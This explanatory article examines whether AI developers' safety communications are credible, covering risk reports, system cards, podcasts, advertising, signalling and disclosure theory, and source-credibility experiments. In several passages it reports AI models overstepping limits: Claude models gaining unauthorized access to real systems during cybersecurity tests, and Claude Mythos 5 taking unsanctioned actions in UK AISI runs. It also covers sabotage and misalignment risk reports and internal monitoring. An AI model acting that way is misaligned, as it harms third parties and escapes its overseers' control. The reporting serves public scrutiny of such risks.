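# The credibility of AI safety communication produced by AI developers

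## What AI developers publish about safety, and for whom

AI safety communication is writing, film and broadcasting about the dangers of AI systems and the measures against them. Much of it comes from AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. They publish test results, run podcasts and buy television time, and their chief executives write essays about the catastrophes AI could cause. Because they also sell these systems, they are interested sources, meaning that they gain or lose depending on what their audience believes.

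A developer can gain by downplaying a danger, which protects its sales and may keep regulators away. It can also gain by playing the danger up, which may make its product look powerful or make it look like the responsible company in a reckless industry.

### Research posts, system cards and risk reports

Developers' researchers publish much of their safety work on company blogs, in posts that read like short scientific papers. One example is *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which examines whether Anthropic's models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Four named authors called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Two named colleagues reviewed the work inside the company, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed it from outside. Anthropic released both reviews with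 the report.

OpenAI's newsroom has a safety section. In *Path to Astra*, posted on September 1, 2026, OpenAI rated its model Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, a rating no earlier OpenAI model had received. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This is a first-party report, meaning that the developer itself publishes the test result or risk judgement. Its most likely readers are researchers and technically minded customers, though safety news can be hard to distinguish from marketing. On OpenAI's *Safety* page, for example, the launch of a product named GPT-6 Cyber appears between a tool for stopping AI workloads and a report on protections for teenagers.

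A developer publishes a system card with a model to describe the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. The developer writes the card itself, and no outside body has to approve it. The likely readers are customers, researchers and journalists covering the launch. Some cards contain awkward admissions. According to its policy page in February, Anthropic (2026) had noted in the cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 that it was finding it harder to rule out that its models had crossed a danger threshold for automating AI research. The company added that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

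A risk report is a developer's published argument about how much danger its models pose, and it can cover models that only the developer's staff use. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, commits it to publishing a risk report every three to six months, on a schedule separate from model releases. Staff experts draft the report, then colleagues, and usually some trusted outsiders, criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve it and inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. The board and the trust must also give their approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models pose anyway.

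Anthropic has committed to a full outside review in a fairly narrow case, when a report covers a model past the company's threshold for automated AI research and is so heavily redacted that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. The trust can also ask for a review. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted text, one of the few firm readership figures for any of these channels.

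Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is the current example of a developer's safety reporting. METR reviewed two of its sections, and the report includes a section for Claude's review of one of the risk assessments. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company disclosed an internal model, apparently more powerful than its top model Mythos, which it did not plan to release. The company also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their makers did not intend, from "very low" to "low".

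Few members of the public will read such a document, and most who hear of it probably do so through a news story like Axios'. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read all 186 pages for *Anthropic Risk Report*. He had been sceptical of these reports but changed his mind because he was impressed by how much the company chose to reveal, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it", which readers outside the company cannot check.

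### Podcasts, films and essays

The OpenAI Podcast began in 2025, with Andrew Mayne as host and mostly OpenAI staff as guests. OpenAI holds the copyright and describes the show as a look at AI "told by the people closest to the work". The *OpenAI Podcast* page in the directory Play Podcasts listed 22 episodes by mid-June 2026, roughly one a month. Many are about products, research or the business. In the episode "Inside the Model Spec", OpenAI researcher Jason Wolfe explains the public document that sets out how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* covers the same subject in writing and explains the order of authority that settles conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. The podcast suits people who would rather hear about the rules than read them.

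*Google DeepMind: The Podcast* dates from 2019 and is presented by Hannah Fry, a mathematician and broadcaster from outside the company. In a blurb reproduced by Play Podcasts, the publisher promises "No hype. No spin". The credits in Google DeepMind's *The Future of Intelligence with Demis Hassabis* name a series producer and an editor and end with the line "Commissioned by Google DeepMind". On the show's official page, Google DeepMind quotes Hassabis, its chief executive, as hoping the series would give people "a feeling for just how exhilarating an endeavour it is". That is a reasonable aim for a science programme, but it is different from scrutiny. Even so, Google DeepMind gave a July 2026 episode to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and one in October to watermarks that help trace AI-made content.

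Neither company gives listener numbers on its show's pages, so the nearest substitute is a chart position. MyPodcastData's *Google DeepMind* page lists the show between 33rd and 70th among British science podcasts on Apple Podcasts over ten days in June 2026, which suggests a modest audience of people already interested in science.

Research videos overlap with the podcasts. Google DeepMind also puts its podcast on YouTube, and it refers listeners to two films, *AlphaGo* and *The Thinking Game*, in the notes to a March 2026 episode. The episode marks ten years since AlphaGo, the company's Go-playing program, played the champion Lee Sedol in Seoul.

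Chief executives also write and give interviews under their own names. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written one major essay on AI's risks and another on its benefits, and gives interviews on both. In an August 2026 post that Willison (2026) reproduced, Amodei agreed that the public has a negative view of AI but denied that warnings from AI leaders were the main cause. He wrote that the problem was "fundamentally a crisis of trust" in companies, governments and the technology industry, and that "a glitzy marketing campaign with a positive spin" would not fix it. Nobody outside the company has to review such a post, and any reviewer inside it works for the author. Interviews allow at least some challenge, because the interviewer can ask follow-up questions.

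Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, argues that Amodei's warnings have worked on engineers, safety researchers, corporate buyers and investors, who take them as a sign of diligence, but that the general public may hear only that AI is dangerous. Gioino compares this to the experience of airlines, which long ago removed the word "safety" from their advertisements because it made people think of crashes.

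### The 2026 television advertisement

In July 2026, Anthropic addressed a general audience with "There's hope in hard questions", a 90-second film. The agency Mother London worked on it, and STALKR did the visual research. STALKR wrote in *Anthropic Asks Some Hard Questions* (2026) that the film was airing "extensively during the World Cup". The film opens with a still photograph of a burning house, followed by stills of a crowd under facial recognition, a person asleep on a city street, and rows of tombstones. Over these images, voices ask questions that Fast Company transcribed in *Advertising isn't the answer to Anthropic's hard questions*: "Can AI be trusted? Who's going to hit the brakes if we need to?"

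Anthropic's *Inviting hard questions* (2026), the post that accompanied the film, presented the film as part of an effort to learn what people hope and fear. The company had surveyed 52,000 Americans and 81,000 Claude users, and it invited the public to send in more questions. On the campaign's website, *There's hope in hard questions*, visitors can hear people from across the United States ask questions such as whether AI will speed up medical diagnosis.

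The reception was mixed. The title of Nield (2026), *Either 'profoundly beautiful' or 'dystopian marketing slop'*, quotes from the reactions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote "i thought this was satire". Fast Company's critic thought the company was presenting itself as the good guy of AI to a public that does not see the technology that way.

The film's truthfulness is hard to judge because it consists largely of questions, which cannot be false. Anthropic is easier to hold to account for the post, in which it promised to track and publicly report what it does about the questions, and to be clear about where it falls short.

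The film continues "Keep thinking", Anthropic's first brand campaign for Claude. Axios' *Anthropic launches first brand campaign for Claude* (2025) described plans to advertise on streaming services, during sports broadcasts and in newspapers, and to partner with influencers and podcasters. Television viewers can recognise an advertisement, but podcast listeners rely on the podcaster to tell them about a partnership. OpenAI has owned TBPN, a daily technology talk show, outright since April 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

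### What only the developer knows

People who distrust what AI developers publish about safety cannot simply rely on other sources, because the developers hold the models, the results of internal tests and the records of how people use the systems.

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Its staff had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of model activity. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, added a fourth case from January. The first search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as severe. Only Anthropic could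 have run that search, and outsiders would need its permission to repeat it.

Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* that OpenAI had paused internal use of a long-running model after monitoring revealed behaviour that its pre-deployment tests had missed. Only people inside the company were using the model, so OpenAI, too, could choose whether to share the evidence.

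Outsiders sometimes have their own evidence. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own cybersecurity tests on Claude Mythos 5 and reported in August 2026 that in nine of 43 runs the model had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic's analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), followed in October alongside an independent report, so the developer was explaining events already on record. This puts the audience in a better position, though the institute tested the model with its usual cyber safeguards off, which presumably required Anthropic's cooperation.

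Closer access also has limits. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw extensive internal data and could share their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may well be a good reason, but readers still have to trust METR where they would otherwise have had to trust Anthropic. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it would let in METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but Huo's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot looked much more restrictive.

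Legislators also depend on what developers publish about safety. METR's president told a US Senate subcommittee in September that policymakers need "reliable, factual information" about what people have actually observed from AI systems (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

### Being believed and being right

Perceived credibility is how competent and honest an audience thinks a source is. Reliability is how often the source's statements turn out to be true and complete. A source can have one without the other. A reader who takes every warning from a developer about its own models for salesmanship will dismiss OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra even if it is correct, and a reader impressed by the technical detail will believe the rating even if the tests overstated what Astra can do.

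Reliability can also vary within a single document. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

A conflict of interest is a secondary interest, usually money, that could distort a professional judgement, whether or not it has done so. Anthropic applies the idea strictly to the outside reviewers of its risk reports. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in the company, and the individuals may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there. No executive of any AI developer could meet that standard, including Anthropic's chief executive, who approves the reports.

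People often confuse two common remedies, disclosure and editorial independence. Disclosure means telling the audience who paid for, wrote or approved a message. Editorial independence means the people who make a publication can decide its content without the owner's or funder's approval. An October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, had disclosure without editorial independence. The three stated at the top that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, and added that it had redacted nothing and that they had changed none of their conclusions. The terms were looser for METR's two November publications. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could tell readers when Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on what was missing. A newsletter has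 editorial independence without disclosure if its funder never interferes and its editor never mentions the funder.

Judging developers' communication therefore requires evidence on three questions. Are their public statements about the risks of their systems reliable? Do the public and policymakers believe those statements? Does disclosure or editorial independence lead people to trust the sound statements more and the unsound ones less? The third is the hardest test to meet, because a label that makes an audience doubt everything a developer publishes, whether true or false, lowers perceived credibility without helping people tell which statements to believe.

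## When an interested speaker should be believed

Someone who cannot inspect a model has to judge its dangers partly by what the developer says. Economists have worked out when a speaker with something to gain still conveys information. On their account, an interest matters only if it changes what the speaker would say. A listener can therefore learn a lot from a biased speaker, but would learn nothing from someone who says the same thing every time, even if that person is sincere.

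### Likelihood ratios

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, makes this exact. In terms of odds:

odds after the statement = odds before the statement × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance that the speaker would make the statement if the claim were true, divided by the chance that they would make it if the claim were false. If the ratio is 1, the statement is equally likely either way, and the listener should not change their belief in the claim. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, built a theory of "good news" on this ratio. One piece of news is more favourable than another if it raises the odds of the better possibility more, whatever the listener believed beforehand.

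Suppose a listener thinks a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, so that 20 out of 100 such models would be. A developer that warns readily issues warnings for 90% of the dangerous models and 60% of the harmless ones, giving 18 correct warnings and 48 false alarms. After hearing one of these warnings, the listener should put the chance of danger at 18 in 66, or about 27%. A more careful source also issues warnings for 90% of the dangerous models but only 10% of the harmless ones, giving 18 correct warnings and 8 false alarms. After a warning from this source, the chance of danger is about 69%. The difference is due entirely to false alarms, since both sources catch the same number of dangerous models.

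A developer inclined to reassure might call its model safe 80% of the time when the model is dangerous and 95% of the time when it is not. If a listener initially sees a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, the developer's reassurance should lower that estimate only to about 17%.

| Speaker | What the listener hears | Chance if dangerous | Chance if harmless | Likelihood ratio | Belief in danger afterwards |
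| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer that warns readily | Warning | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| Developer that warns readily | No warning | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 6% |
| Careful source | Warning | 90% | 10% | 9 | 69% |
| Careful source | No warning | 10% | 90% | 0.11 | 3% |
| Developer that reassures readily | Reassurance | 80% | 95% | 0.84 | 17% |
| Developer that reassures readily | No reassurance | 20% | 5% | 4 | 50% |

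In the last row, the listener's estimate rises from 20% to 50% when a developer that nearly always reassures fails to do so. A departure from a biased speaker's usual message can therefore be strong evidence, even though the usual message is weak evidence.

The percentages here are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for any AI developer. To estimate them, a listener would need to compare past warnings and reassurances with what later turned out to be true, and a model that has caused no harm so far may still be dangerous. In the table's terms, people who think developers exaggerate risks believe the false alarm rate is high, while people who think developers play risks down believe they offer reassurance almost as often for dangerous models as for safe ones.

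### Cheap talk

The table treats the speaker's habits as fixed, but a real speaker chooses words with the listener's reaction in mind, and the listener knows it. Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), the classic analysis, shows that a speaker whose aims differ somewhat from the listener's will give only coarse information, reporting the range in which the truth falls.

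Suppose a model's danger is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100, and its developer knows the value. A regulator wants the strictness of its rules to match the danger, and the developer wants rules ten points laxer. The regulator could not keep relying on exact reports. If it believed the reported number, the developer would understate the danger by ten points. The regulator would then add ten back, and the developer would understate the danger further.

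The developer can still communicate credibly with two words. It says "low" when the danger is below 70 and "high" when it is above, and the regulator responds with the middle of each range, 35 or 85. A developer whose model sits exactly at 70 would like rules at 60, which is equally far from 35 and 85. It therefore prefers the response to "low" when the danger is below 70 and the response to "high" when it is above. If the two sides' preferred rules differ by only five points, the developer can convey three grades of danger. If they differ by 25 points or more, nothing the developer says is informative.

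According to the lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, a speaker can reveal everything they know to a listener who shares their interests exactly, but if their interests are directly opposed, the listener does no better than if the speaker had said nothing informative.

In the example, "high" is more informative than "low" because "high" means at least 70, while "low" covers everything from 0 to 70. A listener who is confident that a developer wants lighter rules can therefore sensibly take its "high" close to face value and read its "low" as covering a wide range of values.

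Most of what developers publish is not pure cheap talk, since a departing employee or an outside evaluator could, for example, expose a false test result. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from talk that nobody can verify to disclosure that nobody can fake, and developers' statements probably fall at many points along it. A chief executive's forecast is near the unverifiable end, while a score on a public benchmark, which others can rerun, is near the other.

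### What silence means

When claims can be verified, a speaker can withhold facts but cannot lie about them. *Disclosure models* (2025), a set of teaching notes from Duke University, credits Milgrom and the economist Sanford Grossman with independently showing, in 1981 papers, that such a speaker may end up revealing everything. Economists call this the unravelling result.

Suppose a developer has tested a model and the result is a 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% chance of serious danger, each equally likely. If developers never published results, listeners would assume the average, 50%. Developers with results of 10% or 30% would gain by publishing, so they would publish. The remaining results then average 70%, so a developer with a 50% result now gains by publishing too. That leaves 70% and 90%, which average 80%, so a developer with a 70% result also publishes. Only a developer with a 90% result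 has no reason to publish, so listeners can infer that a silent developer's result was 90%.

In Milgrom's formal version, a salesman wants to sell as much as possible. He would disclose everything rather than leave the buyer with a worse impression than the full facts would give, so the buyer never underestimates the product. But a rational buyer's estimates must be right on average. If they are never too low, they can never be too high either, so the salesman has hidden nothing that matters.

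The conditions are demanding. The speaker must be unable to lie, disclosure must cost nothing, and the listener must know that the speaker has the information. In Milgrom's model, the buyer can check even the claim "I have reported everything I know".

All of these conditions are harder to meet in AI safety. Publishing the details of a dangerous ability can help attackers or competitors, and Anthropic gave this reason for redacting evidence from METR's assessment of its research speed-up. Outsiders often do not know which tests a developer ran. *Disclosure models*, the second part of the Duke notes, explains that silence no longer implies the worst if disclosure has drawbacks for the speaker or the speaker may have nothing to disclose. A speaker with moderately bad news can then stay silent and be mistaken for one with no news. A developer that fears a bad result may also have a reason not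 to run the test.

Even a completely honest speaker can report selectively, publishing true results while leaving out others that point the other way. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the many facts a salesman has. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and a rational buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. Readers can apply this rule to a launch announcement with three safety results. It is harder to apply to a system card of hundreds of pages, which may include everything but be longer than readers have the patience to read.

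Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested in a laboratory whether real listeners draw these conclusions. One participant had private information and chose whether to disclose it, and another had to act on what the first revealed. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, as the theory predicts, but many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback on how they had done. The senders seem to have understood this, since how much they withheld tracked what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average.

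A laboratory game differs greatly from a system card, but readers are probably even less wary of omissions outside the laboratory. Repeated feedback taught the participants to be wary, but people who read a developer's announcement rarely find out what it left out. A column on the economics site VoxEU concluded that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence".

Milgrom's buyer knows that the salesman wants to sell more, and so suspects that whatever he leaves out is unfavourable. An AI developer's listeners may disagree about what it wants them to think, and unravelling cannot start until they agree. If a developer publishes nothing about a model's ability to deceive its users, one listener may assume that the tests went badly, while another, who believes that frightening results are good publicity, may assume that the tests found nothing alarming.

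### Costly signals and statements against interest

A speaker who cannot prove a claim can sometimes make it believable by accepting a loss to back it. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* explains how this works for states in a crisis. A government with an incentive to bluff can show resolve by accepting a loss that an irresolute government would probably refuse. In terms of the table, the prospect of a loss reduces false alarms. If a penalty for false warnings cut the warning-prone developer's false alarm rate from 60% to 10%, its next warning would raise the listener's belief to 69% instead of 27%.

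CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has applied the idea to AI and distinguishes four kinds of cost. A developer can tie its hands with a public commitment, such as a promise to test its models, that it would be embarrassed to break. It can sink money at the start, for example in testing facilities. It can take on continuing costs, such as those of regular verification. Or it can take on a cost that it may later recover, for example by investing in models that are easier to interpret. A public promise is the easiest of these to make, and it deters a developer only if someone would notice the breach and penalise it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls the general problem "fakeability", meaning how easily a developer can send the signal without doing what it stands for.

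Withholding a product looks hard to fake because the developer gives up sales. DGI's *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland, describes how Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but declined to release the model to the public because of its skill at cyberattacks. However, selected technology partners got access, and the announcement drew a lot of attention. According to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive called it "clearly incredible marketing" and compared it to building a bomb and then offering to sell a shelter for $100 million. Altman is a competitor and was arguing for OpenAI's own policy of broader release, so his remark deserves the same skepticism as the announcement. The episode would be a strong signal if Anthropic lost more in sales than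 it gained in reputation and in business from its partners, but outsiders do not have those figures.

Sacrifices are also weaker evidence of a speaker's sincerity when the speaker stands to gain a lot later. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to crush them. One obstacle they identify is that an aggressive state might make large sacrifices to look restrained if it expected an enormous gain later. A company that hopes to dominate a very large market could make sacrifices to look careful for the same reason.

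A statement against interest is one that would harm the speaker if listeners believed it, whereas the burden of a costly signal comes from what the speaker has to do or put at stake. The last row of the table is the standard case, in which a speaker with every reason to reassure usually does so but this time does not. The arithmetic implies that audiences should give such a speaker extra credit, provided they have the speaker's interest right, and psychologists have tested whether they do.

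That proviso makes some warnings much better evidence than others. When a chief executive says that AI in general could be catastrophic, any lost sales or new regulation would affect the whole industry, while the speaker may get credit for candour. When a developer reports that its own model broke into real computer systems during a test, as Anthropic did in July 2026, the embarrassment falls mostly on that developer, so the admission is more likely to qualify as a statement against interest. Even then, a small admission can serve the developer's interests if it makes people trust a larger claim, such as that the remaining risk is low.

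### The dispute over motive

Many critics think developers' warnings of catastrophe serve the developers' interests rather than go against them. This argument intensified in September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI both publicly warned about their own systems. AP's *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarms, but with motives unclear* (2026) pointed to money and the companies' political goals ahead of the US midterm elections as possible motives.

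The simplest charge against developers' warnings is that they are good publicity. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning of extinction also advertises the technology's extraordinary power. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), extends this to investors, arguing that insiders who say their product could end humanity are also saying that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented sums.

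Other critics see a claim to power in what AI developers say about the technology. According to *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), when industry leaders talk about the promises and dangers of human-level AI, they present themselves as "architects of the AI future", at the expense of democratic control. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) cites Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff, two prominent critics of the technology industry, for the view that stories about an AI takeover distract from the economic and computing power that a few companies already hold.

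The most detailed version of the argument concerns regulation. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes it in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on automated decision-making. Tobacco companies answered bad evidence by calling for more research, and the nuclear industry always minimised the danger of its reactors. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives instead flood the debate with possible future disasters, a new tactic that makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and makes the companies look like the only ones able to control their creations.

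The evidence is mostly timing. Official papers on AI risk from the US government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 did not mention the collapse of society. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, some executives, including Elon Musk, signed a call for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them paused. By September, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the language of a second open letter, signed by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. She was also praising voluntary rules that American companies had designed, and a few months later she pushed to weaken the AI Act. Kayser-Bril finds it more likely that the executives saw how well the story worked, and does not think they met in secret to plan this.

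This sequence fits the charge, but it also fits a more ordinary explanation. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and would have made both executives and politicians think harder about advanced AI, whatever anyone's strategy was. Funding for generative AI also grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, alongside the talk of extinction. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) find no evidence that the talk caused this growth and think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation. The failure to pause is also weaker evidence than it looks. A company that sincerely wanted everyone to stop might still refuse to stop alone. Its refusal would be more reason to doubt its courage, or its confidence that stopping alone would help, than its belief in the danger.

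Swoboda and colleagues also reply to the suspicion that executives' warnings about AI are strategic. They note that executives in dangerous industries typically play down risks, and that deliberately frightening people about AI would be a risky plan because it would probably bring more regulation. Swoboda and colleagues are not disinterested either, since one of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a moratorium.

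Most of the large technology firms have behaved as that reply predicts. Microsoft's Satya Nadella told WIRED in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea "overhyped" in 2018. These companies also sell AI or the computing power to run it, and would gain if customers thought it almost magically capable. If warnings of doom sold products, more of these companies should have issued them. A critic can fairly answer that young companies seeking capital need drama more than Microsoft does, but the theory then applies to only a handful of firms.

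The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that today's company leaders were issuing these warnings before they had an AI company to promote, and that many began before they joined the industry. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

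Altman's early warnings are good evidence of what he believed in 2015. They are weaker evidence of what he believes in 2026, because of what Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. Theories of signalling usually assume that a speaker's character stays fixed, but people's aims change, and so do the people in charge. Altman's public emphasis has changed. In late 2023 he said that he did not think humanity would go extinct, and his September 2024 essay about the coming age of AI did not mention extinction. By September 2026, OpenAI was again warning about AI's dangers. Altman may have changed his mind as the evidence changed, but the early warnings cannot show whether he did.

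### Observations that would separate the accounts

The likelihood ratio also applies to motives. An observation helps distinguish a sincere warning from marketing only if it is more likely under one than the other. Much of the evidence people cite fails this test. For example, issuing a warning at a product launch doesn't show that the warning is marketing, because a sincere developer would also warn then, having just finished testing the model.

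A developer's warnings are more credible when they are selective. If the developer is sincere, its warnings should vary with its test results, so that it calls some models dangerous and others not, and outside testers should tend to agree about which are which. A developer that warns for effect has no reason to keep to that pattern. Consistency between audiences would also be evidence of sincerity. If executives told the public one thing and told investors, customers or their own engineers something calmer, that would suggest marketing, although outsiders usually see those statements only through a court case or a leak.

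Critics' theories also lead to opposite expectations about which rules developers will support. Alexander notes that the most popular theory is regulatory capture, in which the warnings lead governments to let only a few big companies build AI. Developers would then be expected to welcome strict rules, whereas on Kayser-Bril's theory they would want to delay binding ones. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, an attempt at binding safety rules that the governor vetoed in 2024. Their opposition is some evidence against capture and fits Kayser-Bril's account rather well. A critic who holds both theories can explain support for a law as easily as opposition to it, and so learns nothing from a developer's position.

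If a developer supported rules that would burden it more than its rivals, or slowed down while its rivals did not, that would be hard to explain as marketing. A proposal that all developers slow down together, which Alexander describes as part of the recent warnings, is more ambiguous because a general slowdown could also protect whichever developer is ahead.

It would also be useful to hear from people who share the developers' knowledge but not their interests. Swoboda and colleagues report that Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 mainly so that he could criticise the company freely, and he kept warning about AI afterwards. Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers. They were mostly academics with no company affiliation, who may enjoy working on something momentous but do not sell AI products. Over half of all respondents saw at least a 10% chance that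 AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power.

The survey is better evidence about the danger than about anyone's motive. The two are easy to confuse, but an executive can issue a true warning to raise money or sincerely issue a false one. Motive affects the calculation only through the two percentages that make up the likelihood ratio. In the worst case, a developer would warn of catastrophe whatever its tests found, and the ratio would be 1. A listener who thought there was a 20% chance that the model was dangerous should still think so after hearing that warning. Someone who dismisses the warning as a sales pitch and takes that as a sign that the model is safe has lowered the estimate without evidence.

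## Experiments on who delivers the message

Bayes' rule determines how much a listener should discount a message from a speaker with something to gain. Psychologists measure how much people actually discount it by giving different people the same message and changing only the name attached to it.

### The same article under two names

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, ran the classic experiment on this question at Yale. Students in a history course filled in an opinion survey, and five days later one of the experimenters, posing as a guest lecturer, gave them a booklet of four articles. Each article ended with the name of its supposed author or publisher, which was a source most of the class trusted for some students and one most of the class distrusted for others. For example, an article on whether a practicable atomic submarine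 could yet be built was attributed either to Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, or to *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. Each article also came in two versions with opposite conclusions, so neither source always took the same side.

The main analysis covers the 61 students who attended all three sessions, which gives 244 readings. The last two columns show the percentage of readers who moved towards the article's conclusion minus the percentage who moved away from it.

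| Topic | Trusted source (share of class trusting it) | Distrusted source (share trusting it) | Net change, trusted | Net change, distrusted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selling antihistamines without prescription | Medical journal (95%) | Mass-market picture magazine (6%) | 22.6% | 13.3% |
| Atomic submarines | Oppenheimer (94%) | *Pravda* (1%) | 36.0% | 0.0% |
| Blame for the steel shortage | Government planning bulletin (81%) | Anti-labour columnist (17%) | 22.9% | −3.8% |
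| The future of cinemas | *Fortune* (89%) | Film-gossip columnist (21%) | 12.9% | 16.7% |
| All four | | | 23.0% | 6.6% |

The overall gap of 16 points is unlikely to be due to chance, but it comes mostly from two topics, submarines and steel. On cinemas, the gossip columnist did slightly better than *Fortune*, but this reversal is weak evidence because each topic's figure is based on only 25 to 36 readings.

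The source's name made no clear difference to what students learned. They answered 84% of the factual questions correctly when the text was attributed to a source they trusted and 81.5% when it was attributed to one they distrusted. The name did affect how they judged the argument. Among students who had not already agreed with an article, 50% thought its conclusion was justified when they trusted the source and 37% when they did not, although the text was identical. People who distrust a developer may likewise learn the test results in a system card as well as others do and still reject the developer's conclusions from them.

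No group read the articles without a name, so the experiment cannot show whether Oppenheimer's name made them more persuasive or *Pravda*'s made them less so. The difference would matter to AI developers because if a distrusted name makes a message less persuasive, a company could persuade more people by having somebody else publish its findings. But if the effect comes from a trusted name, the company would need an outsider whom the audience already respects.

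### Speaking against one's interest

An AI developer knows more about its own models than anyone else but also has money at stake, so classifying it as simply trusted or distrusted is too crude. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) distinguish a source's expertise from its bias. Expertise is how closely an audience expects the source's reports to track the truth, and bias is how far, and in which direction, the audience expects them to be off. A listener can correct for bias, but cannot correct estimates that are unrelated to the facts.

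Audiences need to know which way a speaker is biased to correct for it, and should give more credence to a speaker who argues against that bias. Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) tested this with what looked like a newspaper interview, in which either a convicted criminal or a respected public official argued for stricter or more lenient courts. According to *Being Human*, a social psychology text from Rozenberg Quarterly, the criminal was about as persuasive as the official when he argued for stronger law enforcement, but unpersuasive when he asked for leniency.

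Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) got a similar result without using a disreputable speaker. Students at the University of Massachusetts read a politician's speech attacking a company for polluting a river. The speech was more persuasive when they believed the politician had a business background, or was addressing the company's supporters, than when they believed he was an environmentalist addressing other environmentalists. The students seem to have considered why he was giving the speech, and to have treated it as weak evidence about the river if his background or audience already explained it.

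The experiment separated two suspicions that people also have about AI companies. The first is that a speaker's background has distorted what they know, as when an engineer has heard only the company's view of a danger. Hiring people from outside the industry would help only with this suspicion. The second is that the speaker knows the truth but tells the audience what it wants to hear, as when a chief executive talks to investors. Letting staff speak without approval would help with this one but not the first.

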